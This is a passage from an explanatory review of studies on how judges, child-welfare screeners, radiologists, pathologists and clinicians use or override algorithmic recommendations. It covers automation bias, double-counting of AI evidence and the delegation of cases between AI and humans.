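To separate the two, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, which falls between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". That leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Albright also estimated that judges had considered the risk level in about 80% of cases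 before the law, using the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40% in lenient decisions for marginal cases.

Defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points on the checklist give more direct evidence. Judges hardly needed the checklist to recognise them as low-risk, yet the share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

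These results make it hard to argue that recommendations only give judges information. They fit Albright's explanation, quoted by McKay, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", but they do not prove it. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because overriding it meant giving a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. All of these motives would produce more lenient decisions, and court records are not enough to distinguish them.

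Fear of blame can also deter people from overriding. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people. The calls came partly because the low bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. An official who expects such a reaction may follow a harsh recommendation that she thinks is wrong. Her agreement would look like automation bias in the records, but training her to be more sceptical of the machine would not help.

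Fear of blame may explain one finding about low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges became 5.6 points less likely to release other, unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. High-skill judges did not react. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the crime was fresh in the judges' minds and made similar crimes seem more likely. Albright points out that the judges might instead have expected more public scrutiny.

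### The same recommendation with unequal effects

Even if a recommendation is the same for everyone with the same score, its results can differ by race if officials follow it more often for one group. In the 2024 draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimated that the Kentucky law increased lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid it. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

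Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. Over half of Kentucky's counties have very few Black defendants, and judges in counties with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge could therefore treat Black and white defendants in her own court alike and still contribute to a statewide gap.

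If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. Judges' overrides widened that gap to 9.3 points, nearly three times as large.

### Child-abuse calls in Allegheny County

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have used the same freedom better. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

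For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

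This shows that the screeners' overrides were not random, which was not shown for most of the mid-Atlantic judges. It does not show that the overrides improved accuracy overall. If most scores are right, screeners who rarely override a correct score can still add more errors than they fix. The study also compared the displayed scores with correctly calculated ones, which can themselves be bad predictions. Selective labels make overall accuracy difficult to measure, because the county learns much less about families it does not investigate.

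The evidence on disparities is clearer. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions. If the tool had decided alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap under the screeners' decisions was 9 points.

However, reversing recommendations at random would also narrow the gap, so a smaller gap does not prove better judgement. If screeners reversed a share r of recommendations regardless of the case, the gap would be multiplied by 1 − 2r, so reversing 27.5% would cut it from 20 points to 9. In interviews, screeners described looking at the whole situation and allowing for what they saw as the tool's limitations, which suggests that their overrides were more deliberate than that. Together with the evidence on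 faulty scores, this makes pure chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show how many children the overrides left at risk.

### Aims that the score leaves out

Officials might reasonably object to all of these comparisons. A judge may know that the risk of releasing a mother is high but release her anyway because her children need her. A researcher who counts only misconduct will record that deliberate choice as a mistake.

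The objection is weakest for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct and explicitly tells them not to pursue other aims. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges were pursuing other aims anyway. To allow for judges who worried about serious crimes and ignored missed court dates, the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which is evidence against the idea that judges gave up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. If judges were only being more lenient towards some kinds of defendant, they should have matched the algorithm within each kind, but at least 74% did worse in every group the researchers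 examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

None of these checks could detect mercy shown for reasons missing from the data, such as the mother's children. Angelova and colleagues accept that in such cases they could say only that a judge fell short of her legal mandate, not that she had misjudged the risk. They also note that their approach would not suit sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims.

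Child-welfare screening is closer to sentencing in this respect. The Allegheny score predicts removal from home, but the screener must decide whether the call justifies an investigation. A family with a long history in the county's records can have a high score even when the caller's only complaint is that a child came to school without a coat. A screener who declines to investigate has overridden the score, but she may still agree with its prediction. To learn whether she was right, the county would need to record what the caller alleged and what later happened to the child, whether or not anyone investigated.

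## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with machine predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Five specialists also judged every case, so the researchers could compare each reading with the specialists' answer. Researchers who study judges lack both advantages, because they cannot remove a judge's knowledge of a case to see how much it helps her, or observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

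### Switching the AI and the clinical history on and off

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. A radiologist saw each X-ray in one of four ways: by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI did not have this contextual information, because it used only the image. For example, a pale patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is the likely cause, and if not, cancer becomes more likely.

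The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It gave a probability for each condition on a list. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results are for two broad findings, airspace opacity (the pale patch just described) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

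Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

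The researchers ran the experiment in three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, a different 15 in each of the four ways. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a given X-ray. Radiologists in the second version seem to have forgotten their earlier readings, because they moved towards a prediction that was on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

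### A more accurate adviser that did not improve accuracy

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining a radiologist's estimate with the AI's in a statistical formula gave a score of 0.88.

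When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they came no closer to the panel's verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who first released the study as a working paper in 2023, report the size of each effect in their November 2025 revision. With the X-ray alone, a radiologist's probability was on average 0.226 away from the panel's verdict, counting "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0. The clinical history reduced this distance by 0.009, or 4%, which was statistically significant. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, which was less than the estimate's standard error. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI than without it.

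Carelessness does not explain the result. The participants and the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients agreed with the panel equally often, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The AI's lead over the radiologists is less certain. If the standard is the average opinion of the other participants instead of the panel's, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had the clinical history. If the researchers keep the panel but drop the cases on which it was unsure, the AI beats 61%. Even so, the lack of any improvement is surprising, because a second opinion from an equally good reader should help unless the two make all the same mistakes.

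Most of the small gain from clinical history was probably real, because the notes help doctors make diagnoses. But the panel had read the same notes and test results as the participants, so a misleading note could have led both to the same wrong answer, which would have counted as an improvement.

### Where the predictions helped and where they harmed

The average was flat because it combined two opposite effects. When the AI gave a probability close to zero, radiologists who saw it agreed with the panel more than those who did not. When the AI was uncertain and gave a mid-range probability, radiologists who saw it agreed with the panel less, and more of their follow-up decisions were wrong. The AI rarely gave probabilities above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to a confident positive prediction.

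The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure about a case and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. In a typical harmful case, a radiologist might see nothing wrong, then raise her estimate after the AI gives a probability of 35%.

Good's theorem implies that an uncertain prediction should at worst be useless to an ideal reasoner. The radiologists must therefore have been misusing the predictions, and the direction in which they adjusted their estimates suggests how. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them.

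### An equation for updating on the AI's evidence

To identify the mistake, the researchers used a model that the economist David Grether developed for studying how people update their beliefs. It works with log-odds, because evidence that multiplies the odds simply adds to their logarithm:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log-odds from her own reading

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The weight b measures how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI's evidence, and d measures how much of her own opinion she keeps. An ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and calculates the likelihood ratio given everything she already knows, so that it includes only the information the AI adds.

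People can depart from this ideal by showing automation neglect, where b is smaller than d, or automation bias, where b is larger. They may also calculate the likelihood ratio as if the AI had looked at something other than the X-ray in front of them. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect. It generalises correlation neglect, the mistake made by the doctor who took a program's agreement as independent confirmation.

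The version of the model that best fits the radiologists includes both errors, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 (0.87 in the November 2025 revision). With b this low, evidence that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only 1.6.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The shadow has multiplied the odds by 6. The AI has detected the same shadow and also estimates 40%. Since it has no other evidence, its estimate adds no information, and the right answer is still 40%.

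A radiologist who treats the AI's 40% as independent evidence and gives it full weight will multiply her odds by 6 a second time. They become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. With the estimated weights,

odds = (2/3)^0.88 × 6^0.26 = 0.70 × 1.59 = 1.11

which is a probability of about 53%. She now thinks the condition more likely than not, although she has learned nothing new.

If the AI had instead based its 40% on a different and independent sign that she had missed, the right answer would be 80%. The same weights would still take her to 53%:

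| What the AI's 40% is based on | Right answer | With the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow she has already seen | 40% | 53% |
| An independent sign she has missed | 80% | 53% |

So a radiologist who treats the AI the same way in every case can still give it too much weight in one case and too little in another. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their readings worse. Raising b would bring her closer to the right answer in the second case but take her further from it in the first.

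### Why underweighting alone does no harm

If a radiologist's only error were to give the AI too little weight, seeing its predictions could not make her decisions worse, given the evidence. Let L be her log-odds before she sees the prediction, x the new evidence it contains, and t the threshold at which she recommends follow-up. An ideal reasoner would end at L + x, but the radiologist ends at L + bx, where b is between 0 and 1. Because L + bx lies between L and L + x, she crosses t only if the ideal reasoner would cross it too. She therefore misses some improvements, but any decision she changes is one the ideal reasoner would also have changed.

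Counting evidence twice removes this protection. She responds to y, the evidence the prediction would give someone who had not seen the X-ray, and ends at L + by. She can overshoot if by > x. This was true when the AI had only seen the same shadow, where x was zero and any change of decision was therefore unjustified.

The radiologist can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI usually gives a 60% chance of illness when an X-ray has a shadow like this one, but this time it gives 30%. She has already seen the shadow, so this unusually low prediction should lower her estimate. But 30% is still above the base rate of 10%, so it looks like evidence that the patient is ill. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate from 40% to about 50%.

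Such shifts can easily change a patient's care. The radiologists' choices imply that the typical participant considered a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm, so she should recommend follow-up whenever the probability of a finding is above one third. If her estimate and the AI's are both 30% because of the same shadow, under the estimated weights she moves to 40% and recommends follow-up that her own reading did not justify.

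Underweighting the prediction is harmless only if she also gives her own evidence full weight (d = 1). At d = 0.88, she gives her own evidence slightly less weight once she sees the prediction, and that can change a decision too. The effect is small: with a threshold of one third, it would by itself push only radiologists whose initial estimate was between about 31% and 33% into recommending follow-up.

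### Testing the explanation

The researchers fitted the model to 11,420 assessments from the second and third versions of the experiment, in which each radiologist also assessed the same X-ray without the AI. They compared a model in which radiologists ignore the overlap with two in which they allow for it. The first fit best, scoring 3.3 on a measure of misfit, compared with 32.2 and 29.3 for the others. All three had b well below d, so the evidence for automation neglect does not depend on which model is right.

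They then divided the assessments into three groups by comparing what the prediction really adds with what it seems to show if one ignores the overlap.

| Someone who ignores the overlap would | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel with the AI | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, but no further than she should | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Move the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
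| Move the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Negative numbers are improvements. The radiologists improved only in the first group, as the theory predicts, and the gains and losses nearly cancel out. An ideal reasoner would have improved in all three groups.

Distance from the panel's verdict is a flawed measure, so the comparison with an ideal reasoner is essential. Suppose the AI's evidence rightly raises a radiologist's estimate from 10% to 30%. The condition is absent in seven out of ten such cases, and in those she has moved away from the correct verdict. Her average distance rises from 0.34 to 0.42, although her estimate is better. Counting wrong follow-up decisions has a similar problem if radiologists consider missed findings worse than false alarms. A worse score when the AI is uncertain is therefore not enough to show that a radiologist updated badly. Stronger evidence is that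 an ideal reasoner, scored the same way on the same cases, would have done better with the AI.

The ideal reasoner's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers built it by training a model to predict the panel's verdicts, so part of its advantage comes from correcting radiologists' own probabilities when they were too high or too low, which has nothing to do with the AI. The pattern of help and harm remained, however, when the researchers first corrected each radiologist's probabilities for such errors.

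Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear being sued for missing something, so they raise their estimates when the AI's probability is higher than theirs and never lower them. This would explain the harm from uncertain predictions, but not why radiologists improved when the AI's probability was near zero, because in those cases they lowered their estimates.

The researchers registered the main comparisons in advance, but not the model or the test between its versions, so this part of the evidence is more exploratory. They also leave open why radiologists count evidence twice. The radiologists may reason badly, or they may reason well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The instructions told them that the AI used only the X-ray, but they could know this without knowing how often it detects the same things in the image as they do, which is much harder to learn.

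### Which radiologists gained

The AI's effect also varied among radiologists, which the averages don't show. About 48% of them did better with the AI on the two main findings. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the participants across 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited.

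How well radiologists know their own limits may better predict how much they gain from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists on 15 findings, treating any probability above 50% as a diagnosis. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Martin also measured each radiologist's calibration, meaning how close their average confidence was to their accuracy without the AI. Radiologists gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI for each standard deviation of better calibration, holding accuracy fixed, and about 0.7 points more for each standard deviation of lower accuracy, holding calibration fixed.

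It makes sense that weaker readers have more to gain and that people who know when they are likely to be wrong make better use of advice. A radiologist who has an unusually bad day without the AI will also appear to improve with it, even if the AI doesn't help, but Martin reduced this problem by measuring each person's accuracy and calibration on other patients. The calibration result is more fragile than the accuracy result, because it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration or only the first version of the experiment. It does not yet justify choosing reviewers by a calibration test.

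### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists cannot combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how it should divide the work if the AI reads every X-ray first. Depending on the AI's probability, the hospital can accept the AI's answer, send the X-ray to a radiologist with the prediction, or send it to a radiologist without it. This is delegation, and the best choice is the one with the lowest value of

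m × expected loss from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

where m is the cost in dollars of missing a finding. A false alarm counts as half a missed finding, to match the radiologists' own choices. The researchers put the radiologist's time at $10 a patient, about what they had paid, and the AI's at nothing.

Weighting the errors matters because simple agreement with the panel can be misleading. The radiologists' follow-up decisions matched the panel's 73% of the time. But the panel found each of the two conditions in only about 15% of cases, so a radiologist who never recommended follow-up would have matched the panel about 85% of the time while missing every patient who needed follow-up.

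An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose that at a certain AI probability, the AI's errors do as much harm as 10 missed findings per 100 patients, compared with 8 for a radiologist alone and 9 for a radiologist who sees the prediction. Using the radiologist alone instead of the AI prevents the equivalent of 0.02 missed findings per patient for $10, so the hospital should use her if avoiding a missed finding is worth more than $500. Otherwise it should accept the AI's answer. In either case, it should not show her the prediction, because her errors do more harm when she sees it and her reading costs the same.

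The experiment's results for airspace opacity were similar. When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, seeing its predictions improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than it did, and they did best without seeing its prediction. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, but never more than 51%, and most of them without the AI's help. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases reduces the cost of errors and saves $4.90 of the $10 cost of reading each patient's X-rays.

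The AI's predictions would be much more useful to ideal reasoners. In the same calculation for ideal reasoners, many cases go to a radiologist who sees the prediction once a missed finding costs well over $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because nothing the radiologist might see in them would change the answer. The argument for keeping the AI and the radiologist apart therefore rests mostly on how people use the predictions, and better training could weaken that argument.

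The savings are calculated as if the hospital wanted to know about one condition at a time, but a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many. If she has to look at it anyway for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little of her time. She might also behave differently if she knew how the hospital was dividing the work. She could infer that the AI was uncertain about any X-ray that reached her, even if the hospital hid its prediction. The calculation leaves out both effects, so it needs testing in working hospitals, as researchers have begun to do in breast screening.

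### An old model, past patients and little practice

The CheXpert model dates from 2019, and part of the experiment ran between January and May 2022, according to the trial registration (Agarwal, 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*). The shares of cases in the delegation rule are specific to that model, so a hospital that uses another should not rely on them. A more accurate AI would probably handle more of the cases. An AI that also read the clinical notes would leave radiologists with less contextual information to add, and its evidence would overlap even more with theirs.

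The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 might also change with practice. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before, but to prepare for this one they received only instructions, a video, figures on its accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They also knew that these were past cases, so their decisions would not affect anyone's treatment.

In everyday practice, radiologists' use of an AI can change a great deal over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American health system that introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The tool moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue and marks them with an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled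 off. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Which is more likely depends on how many of the flags were correct. If 88 of every 100 flags were correct, radiologists must have rejected at least 18 real clots in the first year, and the change was probably for the better. If only 70 were correct, the first-year rejections could all have been justified, and by the second year radiologists were accepting at least 18 false alarms.

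Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not know the true number. They looked at later scans, but only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among patients diagnosed with a clot against the tool's advice, 54% of the later scans showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the tool. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared with treatment. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool was introduced, which makes a large harm less likely but does not rule out a modest number of unnecessary diagnoses.

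## Clinicians given wrong advice by a machine

Hospital records rarely show which of a tool's flags were wrong, but experimenters can insert wrong advice into cases whose answers they already know. Psychologists used this method in flight simulators before medical researchers did.

### Omission and commission in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told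 this half that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission, and following the machine's wrong advice, without checking it or despite contrary evidence, is an error of commission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

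Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses over the whole session than students without it (88.7 against 83.7). They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five.

The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students put the figure at about 82%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

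In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not significantly reduce omissions. In a related study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so the careful pilots may simply have been the kind of people who feel accountable.

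### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
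|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is each group's correction rate. All three groups misread about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. For 40 mammograms with 28 right suggestions, these rates give an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the most experienced. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. Since every reading came with a suggestion, the experiment does not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without one.

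AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the tool failed to mark, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the tool. Readers also looked at these images slightly less with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Their median experience was 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract from the same team by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

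The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. When it marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, up from 21% unaided. One possible reason is that each mark carried a score, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. On one healthy mammogram, the highest score was 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI's false alarms misled less experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false alarms on screen, but only 7 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number dropped from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The study had only nine readers, so it gives a rough idea of how much experience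 matters. Experience may protect more against false alarms than against omissions, because checking a false alarm means looking at a marked spot, while catching an omission means searching the whole image without the tool's help.

### Seven percent in pathology

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests require a minimum percentage. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI model. For half of the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds.

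The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one such test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, the AI was wrong and so was an expert who had been right without it, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The 7% understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right.

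Although the AI caused more harmful switches than helpful ones, it made the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. Both results can hold because most improvements did not move an estimate across the 25% line. For example, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% has made a much better estimate, but the first estimate was already on the right side of the line.

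Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with time pressure and 19 without. The resulting errors seemed larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4, but this comparison rests on those few cases and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. They also point out that pathologists at work face pressure from a pile of samples rather than a countdown on each one.

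### What a planted error rate can show

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that wrong advice on 12 of 40 mammograms is far more than clinicians would get from a system in normal use. An experiment like this can show that wrong suggestions mislead readers and which readers they mislead most, but not how many patients a tool will harm, because that also depends on how often the tool errs.

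In the eye-tracking study, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. A drop of 32 points on those cancers lowers sensitivity over all 40 by about 11 points. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, the same drop would lower it by about 3 points, before counting any extra cancers that readers found with its help. In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By those figures, an AI that is wrong one time in ten would raise accuracy by about 11.6 points overall.

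Such calculations assume that people respond to a wrong suggestion in the same way however rare it is, which may not be true. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. Frequent planted errors could therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be at work. But people may also check less in an experiment, where carelessness harms no patient, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

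### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians would notice a reliable AI system breaking down. Their trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* that November. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also showed a visual trace from a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

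In the first block, participants with the AI were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. In the second and third blocks, they were right more often than the AI, which scored 60% and 50%, but less often than participants working without it. In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong, and participants corrected 58% of them. Anybody who had recognised the pattern could have scored 100% by reversing the AI's answers.

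Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

A malfunction this abrupt is unlikely in a clinic, but poor performance can go unnoticed there too. Sánchez describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot easily work out these error rates.

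### Why wrong advice gets through

Anchoring on the machine's answer is one proposed explanation. In a statistical model of the pathologists' aided estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as evidence of anchoring, but an expert should give a weight of one half to an independent adviser who is equally accurate, and a hurried expert has good reason to rely on advice more. The weights alone do not show a mistake. However, the experts did not ignore the AI when it was wrong, although its poorer predictions influenced them less.

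Another explanation is that people use the machine to save themselves the effort of looking. The mammography readers' shorter and less frequent fixations fit this explanation. The flight simulator results support it less. Students with the aid found the session just as hard as the others did and steered no better, so if they were saving effort, they did not put it into the rest of the task.

The third explanation is that clinicians get little practice at spotting errors. A clinician who handles 50 cases a week with a tool that errs on 2% of them will see about one error a week, and may never learn that the tool was wrong. But rarity cannot fully explain the problem, because the heart-sound participants had seen many errors by the end and most still did not notice.

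### Committing to an answer first

If people anchor on a machine's answer or use it to avoid thinking, a designer could make them think before they see it. Techniques that do this are called cognitive forcing, and the simplest requires people to commit to a view before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. De Jong and colleagues reported a reduction in 2025 with another version, which gives people only a partial explanation of the AI's advice.

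In the heart-sound trial, half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that 13-point gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so judging first may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped by more than about 2 points. Accuracy in that block is the share of bad advice that people rejected, which is much the same measure as in the studies where forcing worked.

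Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell over the four blocks, although the answers were no less accurate. Given what the researchers had told them, such doubt was partly reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time and assumes that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, she should think the AI is right with a probability of

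(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 86%

and so she should usually defer. But she should also expect to disagree with such an AI on only about two recordings in ten. In the last block she would have disagreed on eight. That many disagreements should have made her question the 96%.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's can notice when the two disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Committing first may work better when people have good reason to trust their own answers or can recheck the case with new information. The participants in this trial could only replay the same recording.

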